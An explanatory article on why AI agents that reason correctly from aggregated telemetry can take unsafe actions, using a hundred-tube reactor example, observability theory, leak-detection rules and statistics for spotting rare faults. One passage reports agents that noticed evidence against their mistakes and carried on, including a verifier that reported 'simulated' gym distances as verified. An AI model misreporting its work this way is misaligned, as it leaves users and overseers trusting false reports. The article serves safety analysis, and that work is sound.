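# Why AI agents that reason correctly from summary data can act unsafely

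## How a correct inference from an average can lead to a harmful action

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that receives data about a system, chooses actions and carries them out. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which language models adjusted thermostats and fans in buildings or coordinated a production line, and adds its own, in which agents handle faults in a simulated chemical plant. Such agents work from telemetry, the measurements, logs and traces that a system sends to whoever monitors or runs it. Much telemetry arrives as aggregates, which are single numbers or statuses computed from many readings, such as a mean temperature, a total flow, a 99th-percentile response time or the word "healthy".

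An aggregate figure can be accurate while one of the components it summarizes is close to failure. An agent that reasons correctly from that figure may then choose an action that makes that component fail, even if every sensor is working. Control theory, statistics and fault diagnosis each explain part of how this happens.

### A hundred tubes

Take a chemical reactor made of a hundred parallel tubes. The reaction inside them gives off heat, and a coolant flowing around them carries the heat away. The tubes normally run at 80 °C and are unsafe above 120 °C. One tube has partly lost its cooling and sits at 110 °C. This is a local degraded state: a fault or loss of margin in one place while the rest of the system is normal. The only temperature the agent receives is the mean:

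(99 × 80 + 110) / 100 = 80.3 °C

The agent's task is to increase output. In the past, a certain increase in feed has warmed every tube by 10 °C, so the agent predicts a mean of 90.3 °C, almost 30 degrees below the limit, and raises the feed. Ninety-nine tubes warm as predicted. The weak tube warms by 20 °C and reaches 130 °C, but the mean rises only to 90.4 °C.

The weak tube warms by 20 degrees because it has half the cooling. In a steady state, a tube's temperature above its coolant is roughly the heat released in it divided by how well the cooling works. If the coolant is at 50 °C, a healthy tube is 30 degrees above it, and a tube with half the cooling is 60 degrees above it, at 110 °C. If the extra feed raises the heat released by a third, the healthy tube warms by 10 degrees and the weak one by 20. The loss of cooling makes the weak tube both hotter to begin with and twice as sensitive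 to extra feed, and the mean shows neither. An agent that had the 110 °C reading but still assumed a rise of 10 degrees would have predicted 120 °C, exactly the limit, when the tube would reach 130 °C.

The numbers are invented, but the type of equipment is common. Kern and Jess (2025), in *Modeling of radial heat transfer in cooled fixed-bed reactors*, describe reactors for Fischer–Tropsch synthesis, which makes hydrocarbons from carbon monoxide and hydrogen. These typically contain up to 10,000 tubes, each 2 to 5 cm wide, surrounded by boiling water. In their case, the reaction rate doubles with every 20 °C of warming between 200 and 250 °C. The arithmetic above ignores this effect. In a real tube, warming speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, and past a critical point the temperature rises uncontrollably.

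The agent's inference is correct only in the sense that it follows from the mean and from a rule that fits a healthy plant, though one can object that a careful reasoner would have doubted the rule. A plant with all hundred tubes at 80.3 °C would give the same reading, and there the extra feed would be harmless. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the established term "state aliasing" for cases where two different states of the world look the same to the agent. They point out that predictions made from an aliased state can be fully consistent with one another and still lead to the wrong choice.

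### From the tube to the action and back

| Step | Before the feed increase | After it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the tubes | 99 at 80 °C, one at 110 °C | 99 at 90 °C, one at 130 °C |
| Sensors | 100 correct readings | 100 correct readings |
| Aggregation | mean of 80.3 °C | mean of 90.4 °C |
| Agent's conclusion | all tubes about 40 degrees below the limit | all tubes about 30 degrees below the limit |
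| Action | raise the feed | none, or raise it again |

The third row replaces a hundred numbers with one average, so information about individual tubes is missing from that row and every row below it. If the plant instead had a single thermometer in the pipe where all the tubes discharge, the fluid would mix before it was measured. The information would then be lost one row earlier, at the sensor, and no software could recover it from the reading.

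Safety engineers use the same feedback loop to describe human and machine controllers. In Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction*, a controller uses feedback to form beliefs about the system, called its process model, and chooses its actions based on them. One of Thomas's examples is a spacecraft computer that disables the thrusters in mid-air because it wrongly believes the craft is on the ground. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before they occur. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, insist that an action is unsafe only in some context, and that the analyst must describe this context as the true condition of the system, never as what the controller believes. By this rule, raising the reactor's feed is unsafe while a tube has lost half its cooling, whatever the agent has concluded.

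Wang and colleagues trace harm along a similar path, from a deviation in the agent's picture of the state, through its predictions and its ranking of plans, to the action and then to the data that come back. They assign a failure to the earliest point at which something relevant to safety went wrong. By that rule the reactor's failure lies in the agent's estimate of the state, and its planning is sound. (They also concede that in many reported failures nobody can identify a unique starting point.)

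In this example, the new data make the problem worse because they seem to confirm the agent's rule. The agent predicted 90.3 °C and reads 90.4 °C. If it raises the feed by the same amount again and the tubes respond as before, the mean will rise to 100.5 °C and the weak tube will reach 150 °C.

### Aggregation over components, over time and by sample

The mean in the reactor is taken over components, a case that Niazi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) treat in general in *Clustering-Based Average State Observer Design for Large-Scale Network Systems*. They divide a large network into clusters and estimate each cluster's average state, such as the traffic density in a sector of a city or the mean temperature of the rooms in a building. The average leaves out each member's deviation from it, and within a cluster these deviations always sum to zero. In the reactor, the weak tube deviates by +29.7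 degrees and each of the other 99 by −0.3, so the deviations cancel and the mean doesn't show how the heat is spread.

Summary data can also combine readings over time. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for software telemetry, and its *Observability primer* defines metrics as "aggregations over a period of time" of numeric data, such as error rate and processor use. A tube that spends three minutes of every hour at 130 °C and the rest at 80 °C has an hourly mean of 82.5 °C, so even a separate hourly mean for every tube would not reveal the danger.

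A summary can also use a few readings to represent the whole. If a plant has thermometers on ten of its hundred tubes, chosen without regard to where faults occur, there is a 90% chance that a single weak tube has no thermometer. In material from AFPM, the trade association of US refiners, a practitioner describes a reactor that had too few thermocouples (electrical thermometers). After the operators added more, they saw things that left people "not able to sleep".

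Software can produce a lopsided sample by accident. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that looks for the causes of faults in records of a Linux system's activity. A harness, the code that decides what text the language model receives, sits between the model and the agent's tools. Over 720 runs, this harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the available space. Each cut removed the end of the result, so one list of software containers reached the model in 4.7% of the calls examined, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. On a recording from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 records of the class that contained the cause of the fault.

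How often this leads to wrong answers is less clear. In a controlled test, the agent identified the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, though it made up to 43% more tool calls with the cut. But that culprit was the busiest process in the record and also appeared in other places. On the real deployment's recording, where the culprit did not stand out, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with intact data and 0 of 5 with the cut. Sehgal and colleagues treat the effect on accuracy as an open question, which seems right given so few runs. The comparison is still useful for the reactor, because an agent that sees only the mean has no other data to check.

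### Why operators aggregate anyway

Aggregation reduces noise. If each thermometer has an independent random error of about 1 °C, the mean of a hundred readings has an error of about 0.1 °C, so it is a much better guide to the plant as a whole than any single reading. Aggregation also helps when sensors or computing power are limited. Niazi and colleagues use averages because a large network with few sensors is often not observable, meaning that its full internal state cannot be worked out from its inputs and measurements. Even when the full state can be worked out, doing so may take too much computation.

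Querying logs is also expensive. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) estimates that a large enterprise produces tens to hundreds of terabytes of logs a day. At the paper's quoted prices, one diagnostic query over a day's logs costs $50 for a cluster that produces 10 terabytes a day, and automated checks run such queries constantly.

Summaries are also useful for language models because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once and they interpret bare sensor values poorly. For these reasons, the industrial design described in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a software module to turn changes in raw signals into textual events, worded at a level of abstraction that suits each agent's task. This is sensible engineering, but it means someone decides in advance which differences the agent can see.

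Logs can be shortened without averaging. Removing repeated text saves space and keeps the record of the one tube that differs. He and Yu cite studies in which 80% to 90% of the bytes in logs are repeated boilerplate. Their own format records changes of state compactly, and in their tests it reduced the text a model had to process by 88.8%.

### Four failures that look similar

The same ruptured tube could have other causes, and each calls for a different repair.

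The reading might be false. If the thermometer on the weak tube were stuck at 80 °C, the mean would be wrongly reported as 80.0 °C. A new thermometer would correct that error, but it would change nothing in the running example. Leveson and Thomas describe a borderline case in which a sensor is "correct but misleading". When an aircraft's wheels lock on landing, the wheel-speed sensor accurately reports zero while the aircraft is still moving.

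The agent might reason badly, raising the feed even after receiving all hundred readings, including the one at 110 °C. This kind of failure is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 68 of the runs studied (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before any symptom appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. More telemetry would have done little for those runs. Vyas and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. In a simulated mixing plant with a degraded pump, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the main pump unnecessarily and succeeded in 5 of 10 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10. However, the monitoring system in that experiment located the fault for the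 agents, which is the hard part in the hundred-tube plant.

The goal might be wrong. An agent told to maximise output, with no mention of a temperature limit, could clearly identify the weak tube and still have no reason to protect it. Wang and colleagues call this a specification error, in which the hazard is missing from the rewards, costs or constraints used to judge plans.

Someone might also have tampered with the data. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks from accidents because a defence that copes with random corruption may fail against an opponent who adapts to it. Cryptography helps expose tampering, and He and Yu's system detected all 500 alterations they made to stored records. But they are explicit that a signature authenticates only what the instruments observed, so a signed mean of 80.3 °C hides the weak tube just as an unsigned one does.

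Real accidents tend to involve both missing measurements and a failure to act on existing ones. In May 2013 a furnace at a refinery in Southern Africa overheated during start-up, and 139 of its 228 parallel tubes were visibly damaged. Prior, the engineer who investigated it, found in *PSM Lessons from a Major Reformer Furnace Failure* that the tubes had no surface temperature sensors and the hottest part of the furnace had no gas thermometer. The gas entering the tubes did have a temperature alarm and a limit of 570 °C, but it reached 760 °C, and operators cancelled the high-temperature alarms. Either better measurement of the tubes or a response to the readings already on the panel might have saved them.

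### What the agent needs to see

Whether telemetry is good enough depends on its use. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of how well records of an agent's run support diagnosis, starts from the premise that evidence good enough to detect a failure may not be good enough to locate it. Similarly, evidence that is adequate for one action may be inadequate for another. With a mean of 80.3 °C, the reactor's agent can safely cut the feed, at least as far as temperature goes, because every tube cools whether or not one of them is weak. But the agent cannot safely raise the feed based on that mean. Adding the highest tube temperature would help only partly, because the agent still would not know how strongly that tube responds.

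## What an average leaves unobservable

An agent that receives only the mean temperature of the hundred tubes can still track how the mean changes. A hot tube loses heat to the coolant, exchanges heat with its neighbours and responds to changes in feed, and any of these might detectably affect the mean over time. So a single reading of 80.3 °C doesn't settle whether the agent can infer the weak tube's temperature. Control theory has an exact test for this, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work on observability around 1960.

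### The rank test

The test needs a model of the plant. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, write a general linear system as two equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

For the reactor, the symbols mean the following:

- x is the state, a column of n numbers that together describe the system. Here n = 100, and each number is one tube's temperature in degrees above its normal 80 °C.
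- u is the input, here the change in feed, and B gives the strength with which it heats each tube.
- A is a table of 100 × 100 numbers that gives the effect of every tube's temperature on every tube's rate of change.
- y is what the sensors report, and C is the rule that forms it from the state. For an agent that receives only the mean, C is a single row of a hundred entries, each equal to 1/100.

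(A real reactor is not linear, but near its normal operating point a linear model is a fair approximation.)

One reading of y gives one equation for a hundred unknowns, and watching y over time gives more. The slope of the reading is dy/dt = CAx + CBu, and since the agent knows the feed, it can subtract the second term to get CAx. The rate of change of the slope gives CA²x in the same way, and so on. Derivatives beyond the one that gives CA⁹⁹x add no new information, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). The rows C, CA, CA², …, CA⁹⁹, stacked, form the observability matrix O.

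The rank of O is its number of independent rows, and therefore the number of independent facts the agent can ever learn about the state. If the rank equals n, the agent can work out the whole state, but if it is lower, some states are indistinguishable. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, shows that two states are indistinguishable from the outputs if O multiplied by their difference is zero. The input u does not appear in O, so in a linear system with a known model, the agent can learn no more about the starting state by varying the input than by only observing the outputs.

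Now suppose the tubes are identical. Each loses heat to the coolant at the same rate a, and any two tubes exchange heat in proportion to their temperature difference. Whatever heat leaves one tube enters another, so these exchanges cancel when we add up all hundred tubes, and with the feed held constant the mean obeys a very simple equation:

d(mean)/dt = −a × mean

Here CA = −aC, CA² = a²C and so on. Every row of the observability matrix O is therefore a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), so its rank is 1. The agent can learn only one number about the state however long it watches, and the other 99 of the state's 100 dimensions remain unobservable.

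One of those invisible directions is the pattern from the running example, in which one tube is 29.7 degrees above the mean and the other 99 are 0.3 degrees below it. Suppose one tube in a healthy plant has reached 110 °C and the rest are at 80 °C. With a = 1 per minute, the mean falls from 80.3 °C to 80.11 °C in the first minute and then settles towards 80 °C. The mean would follow the same curve if all hundred tubes had started at 80.3 °C.

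### Asking for less than the whole state

An agent that wants to raise the feed has no need for all hundred temperatures. It would be enough to know a few of them, or some combination. Let z = Fx be this target, where F picks out the quantity of interest in the same way that C describes the sensors. In Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, a system is functionally observable if the inputs and outputs over some finite time determine the initial value of z, whatever the initial state was. They prove that this holds exactly when

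rank of O with F added as extra rows = rank of O

If the target is the entire state, this becomes Kalman's original test. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) lists several equivalent forms of the condition. The easier one to picture is that any change in the state that doesn't affect the sensor readings must also leave the target unchanged. Another is that F is a weighted sum of the rows of O, so applying the same weights to the reading and its successive slopes gives the target.

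For the reactor, the mean passes the rank test because its row is already in O, so adding it leaves the rank at 1. A single tube's temperature fails because its row has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so adding it raises the rank to 2. The difference between two tubes' temperatures and the average of any group smaller than the whole also fail. The rank test does not directly apply to the hottest tube's temperature, which is not a linear function of the state. But the pair of states above shows that the mean does not determine it, because the mean follows the same curve in both while the hottest tube starts at 110 °C in one and 80.3 °C in the other.

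Better software can't recover what the average leaves unobservable. The usual tool for estimating unmeasured quantities is an observer, a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and uses the measurements to correct the model. Fernando (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger*, shows that for any functionally observable target, the number of internal variables an observer needs is at most the rank of O minus the number of independent sensors. With only the mean, that is 1 − 1 = 0, so an observer can't add anything to the reading.

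A popular shortcut for the check can give the wrong answer. It replaces O with a test at each of the system's eigenvalues, the rates at which its natural patterns grow or decay. The two tests agree for full observability, but Montanari and colleagues give a three-variable system in which the shortcut passes a target that cannot be recovered. Their example is equivalent to an object under constant acceleration that carries only an accelerometer, with its speed as the target. The speed cannot be recovered because the accelerometer's readings don't depend on how fast the object was moving at the start. The shortcut is safe for the symmetric reactor because its matrix A is diagonalizable, and the two tests always agree for such matrices.

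### Hidden differences that do not fade

Plants do run on averages, mostly without trouble, and the theory can explain why. In a stable plant of identical tubes, differences between tubes die out by themselves. An agent that assumes every tube is at the mean may be wrong at first, but it will soon be right. Control theorists call a target detectable when an estimate of it can converge to the true value in this way, even though the measurements never determine it.

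A fault breaks this arrangement because it acts continuously. Suppose a blockage diverts coolant from one tube to the other 99, while the total heat removed stays the same. The blocked tube warms to 110 °C and stays there, and the others settle at about 79.7 °C. The mean stays at 80.0 °C throughout, without even the 0.3-degree rise of the earlier example.

Darouach treats such faults as unknown inputs, which affect the state but are not available to the observer. His example has three state variables, two sensors and one unknown input that also affects one of the sensors. All three variables and the input can be nonzero while both sensors read exactly zero. The states fade over time, but only because the unknown input also fades. Darouach therefore defines stronger versions of observability and detectability, in which the sensors must determine the target whatever the unknown inputs do. If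 faults like blocked coolant can occur, a single tube in the mean-only reactor meets neither definition.

A hidden difference can also grow. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, considers two identical units driven by the same input and shows that the difference between them evolves independently of that input. By the same algebra, the difference cannot be detected from their sum. Gilbert warns that such hidden parts of a system may be unstable and can physically damage it if they grow large.

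If warming one of the reactor's tubes increases the heat released in it by more than the heat removed, and the exchange between tubes is too weak to compensate, small temperature differences grow instead of fading. In the linear model, the agent might then adjust the feed to hold the mean at exactly 80 °C while one tube overheated uncontrollably and the others cooled. In a real plant, the runaway would eventually disturb the mean as well, because the linear approximation fails at large deviations, but by then it may be too late to save the tube.

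### Averages and targets in large networks

Niazi and colleagues study the reverse problem, estimating a network's cluster averages from measurements of a few individual nodes. The nodes' deviations from those averages form an "average deviation vector", which is an unknown input in the equation for the estimation error. The spread within clusters therefore generally disturbs even the estimate of the averages, and the error vanishes only in networks with a rather special structure. In other networks, one can choose the clusters and the observer to keep the disturbance small.

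Niazi and colleagues' observer estimates cluster averages quite well. In a simulated flow network with 1,000 unmeasured nodes, 10 sensors and 10 clusters, its error settled at about 0.96%. A more exact design reached 0.64% but took about 370 seconds to compute, compared with less than 5 for the first design. These figures describe only the averages. A cluster has 100 nodes on average, and if one of 100 equal nodes dropped to zero, the cluster's average would fall by 1%, about the same as the first design's error. Estimating the variance within clusters would at least show that some nodes differ, but Niazi and colleagues leave that to future work.

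The symmetric reactor is one of the special cases. Its mean is an ideal summary for prediction because the mean's future depends only on its present value and the feed, not on the deviations. The rank is 1 for the same reason, since a mean that evolves independently of the deviations carries no information about them. In a less regular system, the deviations do affect the average, and that effect is the only way to learn anything about individual members from a record of the average.

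Montanari and colleagues show how much is possible when the sensors read individual components. They draw the system as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first affects the second's rate of change. A target is then recoverable, for almost all numerical values of the links, if two conditions hold. A path of arrows must lead from the target to some sensor, and the target must not belong to certain groups of variables that influence fewer variables than the group has members. The second condition holds automatically if each target's rate of change depends on its own value, as a tube's does. (They also give an algorithm for choosing where to put the sensors.)

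In one simulation, an epidemic spreads between US cities through air travel. An observer used deaths in four cities to estimate the number of infected people in 15 others and predict when infections there would peak. Its error was much lower than that of running the model forward from a guessed starting point. These targets were observable even though the full state of the epidemic was not.

In the reactor, heat passes between neighbouring tubes, and through them to tubes further away, so a thermometer on one tube may carry information about many others. The exchange adds no such information to the mean temperature, because the heat one tube loses and another gains cancels in the sum.

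The graph conditions can mislead when applied to the mean itself. Every tube contributes to the mean and so has a path to the sensor, which makes both conditions appear to hold. But the theorem assumes that each sensor measures a single variable, and its guarantee covers almost all link values but can fail at exact coincidences. A hundred tubes with identical rates are such a coincidence, and only the rank test detects it.

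### Two tubes that cool at different rates

No two real tubes are exactly identical, which raises the question of how much of the result survives. Take two tubes after the feed has stopped, each cooling towards the coolant's temperature without exchanging heat. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures above the coolant. The first cools at a rate of 1 per minute and the second at a rate of r per minute, and the agent sees only the mean:

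dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −r x₂, y = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The observability matrix has two rows, (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, −r/2). Its determinant is (1 − r)/4, so its rank is 2 whenever the rates differ. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove more generally that two observable units whose outputs add up to a single reading lose observability exactly when they share an eigenvalue.

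With r = 2 the determinant is −0.25, and both temperatures follow from the mean and its slope:

x₁ = 4y + 2 dy/dt

x₂ = −2y − 2 dy/dt

When the mean is 5 degrees, a fall of 5 degrees a minute means that the first tube is at 10 degrees and the second at 0, while a fall of 10 degrees a minute means the reverse. So an agent can work out each tube's temperature from the mean and how fast it is falling, provided that the tubes behave differently enough and the agent knows how each behaves.

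With r = 1.01 the determinant is −0.0025. The rank is still 2, so both temperatures are recoverable in principle, but the formula for the second tube becomes x₂ = −200 (y + dy/dt). The two cases from the last paragraph now produce slopes of −5 and −5.05 degrees a minute, so an error of 0.05 in the slope is enough to make one case look like the other. With r = 2, the same error would shift the estimate of x₂ by a tenth of a degree.

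Watching for longer helps little.

| Cooling rates (per minute) | Determinant | Error in x₂ if the slope is off by 0.05 | Largest gap, over all time, between the means for "first tube hot" and "second tube hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 0.1 degrees | 1.25 degrees |
| 1 and 1.01 | −0.0025 | 10 degrees | 0.018 degrees |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | no estimate possible | 0 |

A gap of 0.018 degrees is well below the 0.1-degree error of a mean over a hundred ordinary thermometers, so in practice noise hides the answer. The rank test doesn't show this, because its result is a whole number that is the same whether the rates differ by 1% or 100%.

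Recovering the individual temperatures is far harder in a full reactor. If a hundred tubes all cool at different rates, O has full rank, because its determinant is a multiple of the Vandermonde determinant, the product of the differences between all pairs of rates. Gilbert uses this fact in his proof of the general test. But recovering a hundred temperatures this way requires the mean and its first 99 derivatives, each noisier than the one before. An agent that relies on a mean therefore gets little assurance from knowing that the temperatures are "observable" in the strict sense. A verdict of "unobservable" is more useful, because it rules out every method of estimation that uses the same model and data.

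### When the fault changes the model

The recipe for r = 2 depends on the cooling rates, and a loss of cooling changes them. Suppose the second tube loses half its cooling, and its rate drops from 2 to 1. The two tubes now cool at the same rate, so the difference that made them distinguishable is gone.

The agent does not know this and keeps using the old formulas. Suppose the faulty tube is at 10 degrees and the healthy one at 0. The mean is 5 degrees and falls at 5 degrees a minute, from which the agent calculates that the healthy tube is at 10 degrees and the faulty one at 0, the reverse of the truth. Later readings will not expose the mistake, because they follow exactly the curve that the old model predicts for a hot healthy tube. The agent's calculation is correct, its sensor is accurate, and its predictions of the mean are always right.

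Published tests of observers with imperfect models don't cover this case. Montanari and colleagues varied every entry of the matrix A at random around its true value, and found that an observer for selected targets performed about as well as one for the full state. This suggests that such observers can tolerate small inaccuracies spread over a whole model, but a fault is more often a large change in one place. Montanari and colleagues also say that an observer must be redesigned if the system moves to a new equilibrium, and they describe the performance of such observers under bounded errors in the model and the measurements as an open problem.

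A fault can make a component easier to observe, at least in theory. If one of the hundred identical tubes loses half its cooling, and we ignore heat exchange, that tube cools at its own rate, the rank of O rises from 1 to 2, and the tube's temperature passes the functional observability test. To use this result, the agent would have to know that a tube had failed and how much cooling it had lost. It still couldn't tell which tube had failed, because the mean would follow the same curve if any other tube had failed instead.

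## How large a local fault must be before a summary shows it

The rank test treats the mean as exact, but a real mean fluctuates from one reading to the next. An agent can notice a fault only if it moves the mean by clearly more than this normal fluctuation. How large the fault must be depends on how many components and how long a period the mean covers, and on how much healthy readings vary.

### Dilution over components

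Suppose a fault raises the reading of one of n units by f. The total rises by f, so the mean rises by f/n. Suppose also that each unit's reading fluctuates independently with standard deviation s. (For bell-shaped fluctuations, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of normal, and all but 1 in 370 within three.) The fluctuations partly cancel in the mean, which has a standard deviation of s/√n. The signal, measured in standard deviations, is the shift divided by the fluctuation:

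signal in the mean = (f/n) / (s/√n) = f / (s√n)

In the hundred-tube reactor, f is 30 °C. Let s be 5 °C, which covers ordinary variation between tubes and the thermometers' error of about 1 °C. The signal in the mean is then 30 / (5 × 10) = 0.6. In a healthy plant, the mean is at least that far above normal in 27% of readings, so nobody would react to it. On the weak tube's own thermometer, the signal is 30 / 5 = 6, which would occur by chance about once in a billion readings.

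The fault would have to be 3s√n = 150 °C to move the mean by three of its own standard deviations, a common alarm threshold. The tube would then be at 230 °C, 110 degrees above its limit. In a reactor with 10,000 tubes, the fault would have to be 1,500 °C.

Averaging m successive readings of the mean multiplies the signal by √m, so 25 readings raise it from 0.6 to 3. It takes n readings of the mean to match one reading of the tube's own thermometer. This assumes that the fluctuations are independent and that the agent knows the healthy mean exactly. If the coolant's temperature varies by 1 °C and shifts all the tubes together, the mean's fluctuation rises from 0.5 to 1.1 °C and the signal drops to 0.27. Adding more tubes doesn't average out this shared fluctuation, and neither does taking 25 successive readings if the coolant drifts slowly.

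### Short faults in long windows

Averaging over time dilutes a fault in the same way. Suppose a sensor gives one independent reading a minute, with standard deviation s, and a fault raises the readings by f for d minutes of a T-minute window. The window's mean rises by f·d/T and has a standard deviation of s/√T, so the rise equals f·d/(s√T) standard deviations.

If one of a hundred tubes runs 30 degrees hot for three minutes and has its own thermometer, the signal-to-noise ratio of the fault is 10.4 in a three-minute window, 2.3 in an hourly mean and 0.5 in a daily mean. Taking the hourly mean over all hundred tubes lowers it to 0.23. The best window is exactly as long as the fault, but nobody knows that length in advance.

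Engineers who run online services must choose the period over which an alarm measures errors. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alarms, considers a service that may fail 0.1% of its requests over 30 days. An alarm that goes off when the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1% will detect a total outage within a second, but it could also go off 144 times a day for a service that meets its target. If the error rate must stay high for ten minutes without a break before the alarm goes off, a service could fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without triggering it, although each failure uses up almost 12% of the month's allowance. Google recommends measuring over several periods at once, from an hour to three days, so that the short ones catch severe faults and the long ones catch mild faults that persist.

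### A leak below one percent

On 2 March 2006, a BP worker driving along a pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, smelled oil. A corroded hole about a quarter-inch wide had released 212,252 gallons (about 5,000 barrels), according to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *GC-2 Oil Transit Line Release* (2006). The pipeline's leak-detection system had not sounded an alarm.

Loy (2006), in *Borough mayor questions oil leak detection*, reported that BP managers and state officials believed the leak detection system had been working. State rules required an alarm only for a loss of at least 1% of the daily flow, or about 1,000 barrels on this line. A BP vice president inferred that the leak must have lasted at least five days, because nearly 5,000 barrels had escaped without an alarm. The hole was a local fault, but the operators were watching for it in a daily total.

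BP had already argued to the state that the 1% applied to all its Prudhoe Bay transmission lines taken together, according to *BP fined over late installation of new leak detection at Prudhoe Bay* (Nelson, 2002). The state wanted the 1% to apply to each line separately, and BP accepted this in December 2000. Under BP's reading, a field with four equal lines could have lost 4% of one line's flow before the rule required an alarm.

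The length of the window also matters. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's regulation *18 AAC 75* (2024) still requires detection of a leak of 1% of daily throughput, where technically feasible. Washington State's regulation *WAC 480-75-300 Leak detection* (2008) requires detection of a leak of 8% of maximum flow within 15 minutes. On a line running at a maximum of 100,000 barrels a day, a system that just meets Washington's rule detects a leak of 8,000 barrels a day after the line has lost about 83 barrels, but it may miss a leak of 5,000 barrels a day indefinitely. Alaska's rule covers leaks down to 1,000 barrels a day, though a system that compares daily totals may need a full day to detect one. Alaska also requires weekly flights over remote lines to check for oil on the ground, and this check doesn't depend on the total.

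### Limits on the hottest tube

Before raising the feed, an agent needs an upper limit on the hottest tube's temperature that holds however the heat is distributed, not just an alarm that usually works.

A mean of 80.3 °C gives no such limit, because one tube could be arbitrarily hot if the others were cold enough. The agent can do slightly better if it knows a floor, say that no tube is ever below 75 °C. The hundred temperatures add up to 8,030, and 99 tubes at the floor account for 7,425, which leaves 605 °C for the last one. In general:

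hottest possible = mean + (n − 1) × (mean − floor)

By the same arithmetic, as many as 11 tubes could be above the 120 °C limit. An engineer would dismiss a tube at 605 °C as absurd, but that judgment relies on knowledge of the reactor that the mean and the floor don't provide.

The standard deviation of the hundred temperatures is more useful, because it limits how far any one tube can be from the mean. In 1968 the economist Paul Samuelson proved that none of N numbers can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from their mean. *The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, mentions this result in a discussion of data that cannot be right. For a hundred tubes, the limit is √99, or 9.95, standard deviations. If 99 tubes are at exactly 80 °C and one is at 110 °C, the standard deviation is 2.985 °C and the highest possible temperature is 80.3 + 9.95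 × 2.985 = 110 °C. This matches the weak tube's actual temperature because the other 99 values are equal.

Ordinary variation between tubes changes this result. If healthy tubes differ by 5 °C, the standard deviation with the weak tube included is about 5.8 °C, and the limit rises to about 138 °C. The agent can no longer rule out a tube above 120 °C. Even a healthy plant with the same variation has a limit of about 130 °C, so an agent that required a limit below 120 °C would never raise the feed. With 10,000 healthy tubes, the limit would be 580 °C.

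Percentiles have a different weakness. The 95th percentile of a hundred temperatures is the value that 95 of them do not exceed, and it places no limit on the other five. If the weak tube went from 110 °C to 500 °C, the 95th percentile would not change. Likewise, when software engineers measure the 99th percentile of response times over a million requests, the slowest 10,000 could take any length of time, and all of them could come from one server in a hundred.

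Only the maximum limits the hottest tube directly, to within the error of one thermometer.

### Rare faults among many readings

The maximum has the drawback of being high even when nothing is wrong. With 5 °C of variation, the hottest of a hundred healthy tubes typically reads about 92 °C. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, use the standard result that for large n the highest of n healthy readings is close to √(2 ln n) standard deviations above normal. That is 3.0 standard deviations for a hundred readings, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. Because the highest healthy reading rises so slowly with n, a strong fault in one unit stands out even among very many units.

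*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the maximum deviation with the sum of squared deviations, which is used in the standard deviation and the classical analysis of variance. A fault in one of n units must grow in proportion to n^(1/4) for the sum of squares to detect it reliably, but only in line with √(2 log n) for the maximum to do so.

The table below applies this to the reactor by showing, for each alarm, how large a fault in a single tube must be to cross the alarm's threshold half the time. A healthy plant crosses each threshold about once in 740 readings.

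| What the alarm uses | Fault in one of 100 tubes | Fault in one of 10,000 tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 °C | 1,500 °C |
| Sum of squared deviations | about 35 °C | about 104 °C |
| Maximum | 21 °C | 26 °C |

The weak tube's 30 degrees would set off the alarm on the maximum in 96% of readings, but the alarm on the mean in fewer than 1%.

The comparison changes when several units are faulty. If k units are each off by f, the signal in the mean is k·f/(s√n), so faults of one or two standard deviations start to show there once k approaches √n. Donoho and Jin study the range below that, in which the affected units are too few to be noticeable in any sum. They suppose that n^(1−β) units are affected, with β between 1/2 and 1, and that each is shifted by √(2r log n) standard deviations. For large n, some method can detect the shift if r is greater than

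β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4

(1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4

and every method fails if r is smaller. The maximum reaches this boundary only when β is at least 3/4, which means that at most about n^(1/4) units are affected. For 10,000 units, that is ten. Between about ten and a hundred affected units, each only slightly off, the maximum misses some faults that a better method would find.

Their better method is called higher criticism. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The method therefore looks at how many readings are suspicious and compares that with the number expected by chance. It first converts each reading to a p-value, the probability that a healthy unit would read at least that high.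 For any cutoff α, the score is

√n × (fraction of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

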